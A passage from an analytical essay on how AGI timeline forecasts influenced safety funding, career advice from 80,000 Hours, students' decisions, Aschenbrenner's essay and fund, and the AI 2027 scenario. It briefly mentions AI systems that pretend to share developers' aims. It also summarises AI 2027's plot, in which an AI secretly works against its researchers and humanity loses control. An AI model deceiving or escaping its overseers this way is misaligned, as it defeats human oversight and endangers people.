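| Technical safety team only | $46 million | $157 million | not given |
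| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |

Between 2024 and 2025, spending roughly doubled on the broader measure and more than tripled on the narrower one. Comparing the 2024 figure in one row with the 2025 figure in the other would therefore give a badly wrong result.

In a March 2026 letter, the chief executive described a change of mind after doubting that AI work was as important as colleagues thought and beginning each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow. People with short timelines had since predicted events much more accurately. But the letter attributes the technical team's growth in 2025 mainly to more capable models, which had made safety experiments more practical, so that the field now lacked money and people rather than promising research ideas. The letter also warned that AI giving might not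 rise dramatically in 2026, because staff would be busy helping to create new organisations, but within months Coefficient expected it to almost triple.

One of Coefficient Giving's two reasons for the acceleration is that many experts think transformative AI "may arrive sooner than they previously expected", perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had also shortened their timeline, citing rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the tools. That list includes no book or scenario, so it is evidence that a forecast influenced the budget, but not that a popular narrative did. The same person thought most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

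The other reason is "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding", which Coefficient expects partly because of the AI boom. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now should help them use much larger sums later. This argument would hold even if nobody had changed their forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Coefficient is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, which shorter AI timelines do not obviously explain.

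The two reasons can also conflict. If transformative AI were two years away, it would make little sense to spend that time preparing organisations for donors who might not arrive until the third year. Preparing for them would make sense if it were fifteen years away, but would be less urgent. Karnofsky gave at least a rough account of how much his 2016 estimate mattered on its own, but Coefficient has not published how much of the increase it would have made for either reason alone.

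### Grants in twelve days

Some changes followed more directly from the forecast. In 2025 Claire Zabel, a senior staff member, started a team to work out what Coefficient should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams continue to prepare for a range of dates. As their timelines shortened, Coefficient's grantmakers also spent more time finding people to start organisations they thought were missing, and closed an open call for research proposals to free up time for this.

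Approvals became faster. A typical grant now needs active agreement from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Grants also became larger. Coefficient committed $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will expand research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

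Several of these grants will still take years to produce results. A new institute has to hire researchers, and mathematicians who change fields have to learn a new subject. Coefficient's own best example of a successful early grant is the $250,000 it gave in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS took years to grow from a first group of five fellows to its current size of about 100 people at a time. If the shortest timelines are right, a similar project founded in 2026 may not have time to become equally useful.

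### The OpenAI grant as a warning

Critics of this haste point to the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy acted on the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early, chose a company where its advisers worked, and helped an organisation that later became a leading competitor in the race to build AGI. When Coefficient advertised for more grantmakers in 2026, one commenter wrote that the grant looked terrible in hindsight and was a reason to take care. Others asked why Coefficient needed so much staff time, since they could easily name established organisations able to use another $10 million.

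The OpenAI grant is an imperfect example of haste, because Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI and consulted other laboratories, safety organisations and technical advisers before making it. If the grant was a mistake, the error may have been in judging that a board seat would make OpenAI safer, and staff might have reached the same conclusion through a slower process.

In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one defender of the grant thought it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the money. The defender, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken with Karnofsky, thought the company would more likely have looked for new investors and created its for-profit arm sooner. The defender also said that Karnofsky, while on the board, had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance,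 but conceded that his influence was hard to establish.

Another participant answered that money could still have mattered after OpenAI had started. If each attempt at a breakthrough costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of success, a laboratory with $30 million has about a 26% chance of at least one success. If it already has $100 million, another $30 million raises its chance from 63% to 73%. The defender objected that OpenAI could have raised the missing money elsewhere, perhaps at a lower valuation, after smaller signs of progress. They disagreed about how easily OpenAI could have replaced the grant, and the public record does not settle this.

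Coefficient's grantmakers reply to the general objection by arguing that delay has drawbacks too. They say that if they hire one fewer grantmaker, tens of millions of dollars may sit unspent for another year. They say they have removed steps that delayed grants clearly above their standard, but expect to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones. They tell critics who wanted simpler and quicker grants that finding a founder for a missing organisation takes much more time and knowledge than responding to an application, and that some applicants who look strong from outside have weaknesses only a well-informed grantmaker would know about.

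That reply depends on grantmakers learning from earlier decisions. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to review the OpenAI partnership in depth after three years to see whether it had made any concrete difference. People who later searched for a published review did not find one. Coefficient now requires fewer approvals for a typical grant, and its commitment to Resolution is more than five times the size of the OpenAI grant.

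## What safety workers say brought them into the field

Open Philanthropy also funded student groups, courses and career advice. To find out whether these worked, in 2020 and 2023 it surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had most influenced their careers. The two surveys are the best available evidence of how much reading has influenced the careers of people in AI safety, but they don't separate the effect of a book's forecast from the effect of its argument.

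### The 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, 217 people answered a survey by Open Philanthropy, which had invited people its staff and advisers knew and expected to do unusual good in their careers. Most were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes preventing engineered pandemics as well as AI safety. Rose describes the results in *Introduction & Takeaways* as mainly "data about success stories", with little about people who turned away from such work.

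The survey used an unusual measure of influence. Respondents named what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, not simply what had brought them into the field. Someone could therefore credit an employer they had joined years after choosing the field. Open Philanthropy also weighted respondents by how valuable it thought their careers were. OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them, because its employees received high weights and tended to credit their employer.

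Respondents first named the four factors of any kind that had helped them most, before seeing any list. They then rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, and chose the three that had helped most. A rating of "slightly helped" added one point to an item's score, "helped" added three and "helped a lot" added ten, while ratings of harm subtracted points on the same scale.

| Type of influence | Share of credit among the 34 listed items | Share when named people are included |
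|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Written works | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |
| Particular people, through direct contact | not included | about 30% |

The right-hand column is less certain because it comes only from the open question about four factors. It also leaves out most of the 867 answers. About 62% of the answers were neither a listed item nor a particular person, and many of these, such as a supportive family, had nothing to do with effective altruism. Books, blogs and other written works therefore made up only about 6% of all the factors that respondents considered most important.

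The results also depended on how staff asked the question. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents were given a list of influences, but 13th or 15th when they named influences without one. Staff advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, because respondents knew who was asking and the funder could see who gave each answer.

Another set of questions covered how people first came across effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's work on existential risk and occasionally Kurzweil's futurism. The median respondent was 20 at the time, and the median year was 2015. Open Philanthropy found that 79 of the 217 first contacts, or 36%, involved someone the respondent knew personally. In about a quarter of cases that person was the main route. If a friend only mentioned a story and the respondent then got absorbed in it, staff credited the story.

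The sources that introduced people were often not the ones they later considered important. The blog Wait But Why introduced half as many respondents as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Some of these readers started with Tim Urban's essay on superintelligence, others with his post about careers. Only a few respondents counted the blog as an important influence on their lives. Bostrom's work introduced fewer people than school and university classes did, but it was among the strongest influences overall. A popular account of AI's future may therefore start some people on this path even if they later credit something else.

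### The 2023 survey

The second survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations as well as people early in their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a member of Coefficient Giving's field-building team, reports how many respondents, unprompted, named each influence among their top four.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
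|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| *Cold Takes*, Holden Karnofsky's blog | 5 | 2% |

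Writing was clearly important to many people, but much of it was not about when AI would arrive. Singer and MacAskill are best known for arguments about how to do good, and Yudkowsky wrote a lot about clear thinking as well as AI. *Cold Takes*, which only five people named, is probably the closest on this list to a timeline narrative, since Karnofsky used it to argue that transformative AI could well arrive this century.

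The survey has serious biases. The funder chose respondents informally and found some of them through the programmes it wanted to evaluate, which probably raised the share who credited those programmes. Respondents also knew that the funder was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that it was funding. Most of the effects they described dated from 2020 to 2022, so the survey is also a poor guide to the influence of anything published since.

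Neither survey can show how many people would have entered the field anyway. Suppose five members of a student group go into AI safety, and three of them would have done so without the group. All five may sincerely name the group as a major influence, although it added only two people to the field. The same problem affects books. To estimate how many careers *Superintelligence* changed, a researcher would also need to know about the readers who finished it and went into other fields.

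### From a book to an organiser to a recruit

The low figures for written works may understate their influence. A student persuaded by a book might start a group that recruits ten others, who may never have read the book. If all eleven were surveyed, one might mention the book and the other ten the group.

Ryan Kidd's is one of two career stories in the 2026 post that illustrate this. He read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, at school, but did not expect AGI soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. He was then a physics doctoral student in Australia and helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland. He ranks that group as his most important influence and Ord's book *The Precipice* as the second. The book persuaded him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on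 it immediately. He took part in the training programme MATS, wrote to an organiser about how to improve it, and has helped lead it since late 2022.

Somebody handed Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he went on to study machine learning to prepare for safety work. He joined MATS in early 2023, soon after Kidd began running it, and decided while there that the biggest problem was AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims. He thought nobody was testing for this, so he founded Apollo Research to do it. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

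Hobbhahn's list of what mattered most begins with the people who were already thinking about AI safety and encouraged him to join them, followed by the personal grants that made leaving a conventional career seem less reckless. The list doesn't include *Superintelligence*. The book may still have been necessary, but his path into the field began when someone gave it to him, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Bostrom.

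Both stories come from a grantmaker who wanted to persuade more people to do field-building, chose the examples and used an AI model to summarise them. They show that a text can influence an organiser who then recruits someone else, but not how often this happens. In the 2020 survey, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of all the credit that respondents gave to effective altruism groups. A book that reached the right few students at those universities could have influenced the field far more than its sales would suggest.

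The funder, whose field-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, used such evidence to argue in the post that many people about to join research or policy organisations would do more good by recruiting others. One commenter, who expected AI to be better than top experts by 2028, objected that perhaps half of those who started in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The grantmaker replied that many recruits, including some university students, do useful work within a year. On that view, a short timeline weakens the case for reaching schoolchildren but leaves most other recruitment worthwhile. Hobbhahn, however, took about eight years to go from reading *Superintelligence* to co-founding Apollo.

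### 80,000 Hours and "AGI by 2030"

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also covered subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and factory farming. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. 80,000 Hours (2025) called AGI by 2030 "plausible" and said this was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.

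It based this on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of whether companies could keep expanding their training runs, the views of people inside those companies, and a review of the arguments for and against short timelines. It also argued that governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who entered the field soon could help shape them.

After the decision, staff expected about 80% of episodes on the organisation's main podcast feed to focus on AI over the next two years, up from 12 of 38 in 2024. The organisation expanded its video work, which soon included a film about the scenario *AI 2027*. It also planned to do more headhunting, became more selective about listing jobs unrelated to AI and largely stopped researching careers in other fields, though its old articles stayed online.

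80,000 Hours wrote that the forecast of a shorter timeline was a main reason it narrowed its work in 2025. But it had already put AI first for nine years, and many of its staff thought it should, so the forecast explains the narrowing better than it explains the choice of AI.

### Objections from effective altruists

The announcement upset many people in the effective altruism community. An organiser at the University of Chicago said the group would probably stop sending students to 80,000 Hours for individual advice at the end of its introductory course, because the organisers no longer felt they could present the advice as useful for any cause. University groups and 80,000 Hours were the two most common influences in the 2023 survey, so a decision meant to bring more people into AI safety risked weakening an existing route into the field.

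A co-founder of a French charitable-giving organisation said they had found 80,000 Hours while looking for general advice on doing good, and would have skipped a site about AI. Years later, AI received the largest share of their donations. Staff at 80,000 Hours accepted that their new message about AI might lose such readers, but hoped its urgency would attract others, including older people.

One commenter also objected to the evidence, pointing out that an AI system could satisfy the Metaculus question by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. None of these tasks takes days or weeks, although much human work does. The chief executive of 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" for AGI and said it was included mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Yet when another critic cited a 2022 forecasting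 tournament as evidence against short timelines, a colleague of the chief executive relied on the same Metaculus question, whose forecast had moved from about 2057 to 2030 since March 2022.

Some critics agreed that the problem was urgent but rejected 80,000 Hours' advice. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller saw no credible way for the transition to AGI to go well and thought the organization should campaign to stop it. He also argued that 80,000 Hours had already done harm by encouraging talented young people to join AI companies, which could then use them to look responsible while racing ahead. Staff replied that they were less pessimistic than Miller about safety and more pessimistic about stopping development worldwide, but that their new focus included research on how a pause might work.

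Others worried about what would happen if AGI came late. A staff member at 80,000 Hours conceded that slow progress could damage the organisation's reputation, but said it would be good news for the world. A later critic complained that 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done" about how to do the most good. Koehler, who runs its website, answered that people and organisations have always needed intermediate goals.

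### What happened when the date moved

On the 80,000 Hours website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026. The organisation then changed the phrase to "AGI within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

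In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) used a still later date, expecting AI that could do the most economically valuable mental work "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. It says in a footnote that readers should not treat this as its current forecast. It chose a conservative date so that the document would not need frequent updates.

These statements are consistent, since a forecaster can think AGI plausible by 2030, more likely in the five years after that, and likely by 2040. But the recommendation stayed the same while the date in the text moved by up to ten years. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours still focused on advanced AI and aimed to reach capable, altruistic people aged about 18 to 45.

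The exact date therefore seems to have mattered less to staff than the belief that AGI might well arrive within a few years, so a modest delay gave them little reason to return to other causes. They had also said in 2025 that they would need fairly strong reasons to change the new strategy. It is harder to tell whether a much longer delay would change their minds, or whether an organisation that has reorganised around a forecast finds it difficult to reverse course.

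### From 400 people to 1,100

80,000 Hours justifies its focus partly by saying that "only a few thousand people" work on the risks of advanced AI. An outside count is lower, at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 by September 2025. Over that period, technical research grew from 300 to 600, and policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500.

For the 2025 figure, the compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on AI safety at each. The search found 70 technical organisations, two of which had closed, and 45 others. The total grew by about 40% a year between the two counts, though some of the increase may be due to a more thorough search.

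Several commenters thought the 2025 count was too low. It covers people at organisations known for safety work, so it misses university researchers and company engineers who do similar work without calling it safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that the centre had 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, compared with 10 on the list, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. Another commenter knew of dozens of organisations the compiler had left out.

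The list also overcounts some organisations. It gives 25 full-time-equivalent staff to a Cambridge centre that studies AI and society, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. It includes the research organisation Apart twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The compiler accepted that the count was only a proxy for the size of the field. The omissions probably outweigh the double counting.

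Technical safety work began to grow quickly around 2020, and non-technical work sped up around 2023. The best-known AI scenarios of 2024 and 2025 came too late to have started this growth, though they may have added recruits later.

Some people who enter the field through safety programmes go on to work on making AI more capable. In the discussion of the 2026 field-building post, someone at MATS said its alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. Another commenter argued that efforts to build a community around existential risk had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may have done more harm than good. The grantmaker answered that anyone who blames the community for those companies should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe.

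### Students who cut their studies short

Forecasts have directly influenced some students' decisions. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, retells her story from an August 2025 Forbes article. By then Blair was a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and did not plan to return.

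Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had been active in its AI safety club, gave Forbes a different reason for leaving early. He expected AGI in about four years and full automation of the economy in five or six, so each year at college would use up part of a short career. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told the magazine that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely. If he is right, a student who left for this reason would have given up a degree because of a mistaken forecast.

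Other students stayed in college but changed what they studied. *College life with short AGI timelines* is one student's account of avoiding time-consuming courses in subjects such as operating systems and statistical theory, while keeping obviously useful ones such as linear algebra. The student spent the time saved on supervised safety research, field-building and part-time work. Decisions like this are easy to miss. The students still graduate, and no record shows which courses they skipped because of a forecast.

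Safety workers rarely give short timelines as their only reason for entering the field. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a student lists short timelines among the strongest arguments for leaving, along with the quality of the education, their own abilities and the time that coursework takes from other projects. As language models improved, Adam Kaufman, another person in the 2026 career stories, became convinced that AI risk was urgent, but he might not have taken time off from Harvard without a job. He did so after enjoying a MATS placement at Redwood Research, which then employed him.

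*How do I plan my life* was written by a student due to graduate in 2028 who considered dropping out after looking at prediction markets and experts' forecasts. One market gave AGI a 48% chance of arriving before 2028, and the median on Metaculus was 2030. The student could not finish a doctorate before 2031 and also worried that existing AI would make programming jobs scarce. The student cites probabilities and no particular story, so this case comes closer to showing a response to a date alone than most of the evidence about books does.

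Nobody seems to have counted how many students have made such choices. The known cases come from people who wrote about their decisions or spoke to a reporter, and dramatic departures are more likely to attract attention than decisions to stay. These cases show that timelines changed some careers, but not that students are leaving degrees in large numbers.

Advice to these students is mixed. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that a doctorate is often the wrong choice for reasons unrelated to AGI, and that many people can start safety work without one. But it acknowledges that very short timelines make years of general training look worse. Such timelines may also mean that today's methods will lead to AGI, which would count against a PhD because universities have less access than companies to the most advanced models.

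Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests that people plan around their career stage as well as when AGI might arrive. In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), he set out three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau. A senior official may have more influence now than at any later time, while a new graduate may have little to offer if AGI arrives by 2029 but much more in a slower scenario. He therefore thinks not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

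Leaving college early can also limit what a person can do for AI safety. One researcher who dropped out to join the field later warned others that a bachelor's degree still mattered there. Even people who knew the researcher's work, and did not need a degree as evidence of ability, had to consider how it would look to work with someone who lacked one.

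## Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Two widely read accounts put AGI as close as these students feared. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is a 165-page essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a fictional history of the next few years by a team that included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI. Both describe AGI arriving in about 2027, during a race between the United States and China. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win, whereas Kokotajlo's team later called for a pause.

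### Counting in factors of ten

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power behind the best models grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms contributed as much again. Together, these gains multiply a model's effective computing power by ten each year and by 10,000 in four years. He compared GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and those of GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student's, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. He also counted on "unhobbling", which means removing limits on how a model can use the ability it already has, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that works through a task by itself. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

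Aschenbrenner had trend lines for both hardware and algorithms, while Kurzweil had one only for hardware, so Aschenbrenner's forecast depended less on an unpredictable insight. But his readers still had to accept that another 10,000-fold gain from hardware and algorithms combined would improve models as much as the last one had, and that one such gain would turn a model as capable as a smart high-school student into one that can do nearly all mental work. In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Kannegieter objected that the case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

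Aschenbrenner argued that once AI could do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies might make a decade's algorithmic progress in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade's progress is a factor of 100,000. He expected the resulting superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought the leading American laboratories protected their secrets so badly that they were handing them to the Chinese Communist Party. He thought no start-up could manage superintelligence, and predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He considered controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, though he warned that failure could easily be catastrophic.

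Aschenbrenner mixes forecasts with advice. He predicts that the government will start an AGI project, and he urges that the free world "must prevail." An official who reads both may conclude that such a project is already overdue. Van Lente described this step from promise to requirement.

### A hedge fund with the same name

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund called Situational Awareness when he published the essay. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*, Goldman (2025) describes how the essay and the fund reinforced each other. The fund bought shares in companies likely to gain from AI, such as chip makers and power companies, and bet against industries that might fall behind. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, an investor could "maybe make 100x". The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half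 of 2025, and by October it managed more than $1.5 billion.

The essay helped attract at least one investor. Graham Duncan, a longtime hedge fund investor, told Goldman that he found it provocative. He put his own money into the fund and became an adviser to it. But some of the first backers knew Aschenbrenner before the essay. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and the investor Nat Friedman reportedly got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Personal acquaintance may explain the seed money just as well as the essay does. The fund's director of research was Carl Shulman, who in 2009 had questioned Shane Legg's narrow range of dates.

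Other investors began to rely on Aschenbrenner's judgement. In January 2025, AI shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model, and his fund bought while others sold. According to Goldman, a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." MacKenzie would expect this kind of certainty from an analyst who had no part in making the forecast.

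In *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, Roytburg (2026) puts the fund's peak at $45 billion and cites a Wall Street Journal report that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. In July 2026, shares in memory-chip makers fell by about 30% as traders worried that spending on AI was not producing clear returns. Rival traders bet that Aschenbrenner would have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, he sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. In a letter to investors, he compared this to a bank run. Citadel, a much larger investment firm, bought most of his publicly traded shares at more than 10% below the market price. The fund lost 67% that month and was left with about $10 billion, though it was still up 80% for the year.

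Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gives a different figure for the fund's size before the crisis, more than $20 billion. If investors neither added nor withdrew money, a 67% loss that left $10 billion implies the fund had about $30 billion at the start of July. The published figures may therefore refer to different dates or treat borrowed money differently. In November 2026 the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. Aschenbrenner was discussing whether to borrow again.

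The fund's investors were willing to back the narrative with money, but its returns are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Heavy spending on AI can raise chip makers' share prices whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2040. Buying shares from another investor doesn't give a company new money, though a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise some. A former strategist in the effective altruism community told Goldman that a fund of this size was still "meaningfully providing capital".

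The same person complained that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Many safety researchers felt betrayed because Aschenbrenner came from their own circles. He had worked at the FTX Future Fund and then on the OpenAI team that studied how to control superhuman systems, and they thought he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. Others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad that more people would hear them. An AI governance expert Goldman interviewed said the ideas were not new, and that Aschenbrenner had taken the common wisdom of the leading AI companies and packaged it well.

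### The call for a Manhattan Project

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, read the essay and thought that "some general or national security person" would read it too and decide to act. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, and that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) proposes that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a national priority rating. Aschenbrenner's essay had predicted a government project only five months earlier and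 may have influenced the recommendation, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, gave other reasons for it. He argued that everyone was heading towards AGI and the United States had to get there first. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. He chose the comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings because the government had carried out both through contracts with industry. He did not mention Aschenbrenner in the published part of the interview. He may have read the essay and not mentioned it, or he may have found the idea elsewhere.

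The commissioners could have found the idea elsewhere. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could secure such a project, notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea mainstream. It mentions the commission's proposal separately, as one of a growing number of calls for government involvement. This supports the view that Aschenbrenner made the idea more familiar, but not the view that the commissioners took it from him.

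The proposals also differ in content. Aschenbrenner's essay has one chapter on protecting laboratories from spies and another on controlling superintelligence, but the commission's two actions address neither. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the United States had AGI than China. The recommendation gives no date for AGI. If the essay did influence the commissioners, they adopted its concern about rivalry with China but left out its forecast and much of its warning.

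The commission's own research does not explain the recommendation well. According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the 793-page annual report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendations, and offers no evidence for one commissioner's claim that China was racing towards it. The report also defines AGI inconsistently, both as matching people and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. The idea therefore probably came from outside the research, whether from Aschenbrenner, AI companies or Kuiken's own contacts. The case for Aschenbrenner's influence rests on timing and on his essay's wide circulation in Washington. An email, draft or testimony citing the essay would make that case much stronger.

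In May 2026, Dubach judged in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that most of the technical predictions he had checked were on track, but that most of Aschenbrenner's political recommendations had not been carried out. Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the United States had loosened export controls although Aschenbrenner had wanted tight security. Some of his deadlines had not yet passed.

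Aaronson told Goldman he was more worried that people who wanted the United States to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner did not share their view. Officials might then cite it without having been persuaded by it.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a leading forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. They wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the story to make it more engaging.

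AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is a few months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain uses AI to write code and then to do research, so each system helps build a better one. Its researchers eventually catch one of these systems, Agent-4, working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In the first ending the team wrote, the company keeps racing and humanity loses control. The team then added a more hopeful ending, in which the company slows down, to show how things could go better from roughly the same starting point.

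Kokotajlo and colleagues described the scenario as a prediction and "not a recommendation". A reader could still find advice in it, since the company that slows down fares better than the one that races. They also invited sceptics to bet against them and offered prizes for rival scenarios. One accepted bet is for $100 at even odds on whether AI will be able to outperform the best human programmers by the end of 2028.

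Some critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, rejected the near date altogether. Others accepted much of the story but disputed particular steps. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, collects several of these objections and its replies in a post titled *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

Steve Newman questioned the speed of the final stage in AI 2027. AI 2027 estimated that people working without AI's help would need about a century to reach superintelligence, but that AI would shorten this to about a year. Newman put the implied speed-up at about 250 times. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 1% of the work still goes at the old pace, the whole can go at most 100 times faster. For a speed-up of 250, at most 0.4% of the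 work can stay at the old pace, so a single bottleneck would be enough to make the forecast wrong. The AI 2027 team endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best researchers at every task, no human task remains to slow it down. Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck. He thought AI might use the same computers far more productively than people do, but was unsure by how much.

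Peter Johnson found a weakness in one of AI 2027's two forecasting models. The model allowed for the possibility that each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months. The model therefore produces AGI within a few years, however weak today's systems are. The team admitted that they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made clearer how strongly it affected the result. They still thought the pattern was realistic for recent AI, and said they had relied more on their other model.

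Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario underestimates humanity's defences. Even its pessimistic version includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. In his view, a world that could develop these would also have far better ways of protecting itself, yet in the story only the hostile AI becomes much more capable.

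### Nearly a million visits

The scenario quickly found a large audience. The AI Futures Project reported that within a few weeks almost a million people had visited its web page and 166,000 had watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Kokotajlo appeared on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, so the story reached audiences with different politics.

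These figures measure attention. A visitor may have only glanced at the page or may have changed careers after reading it, and someone invited to speak at OpenAI may be addressing people who already agree. Vice President JD Vance's interest matters more because of his position, but 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* says only that Vance "claims to have read the report". Even if he did, that doesn't show that he accepted its forecast or that it changed a policy.

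The clearest effect on recruitment is a 40-minute film about *AI 2027*, the first long video from the new 80,000 Hours video programme. The organisation announced the film to its more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers and recommended it to people considering a career in reducing AI risk. A career adviser was now spending money and staff time to spread a particular timeline narrative. But 80,000 Hours had announced its decision to focus on AGI in March 2025, a few weeks before the scenario came out. *AI 2027* therefore helped it recruit but did not prompt that decision, unless staff were responding to an early draft.

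### The most likely year and the median year

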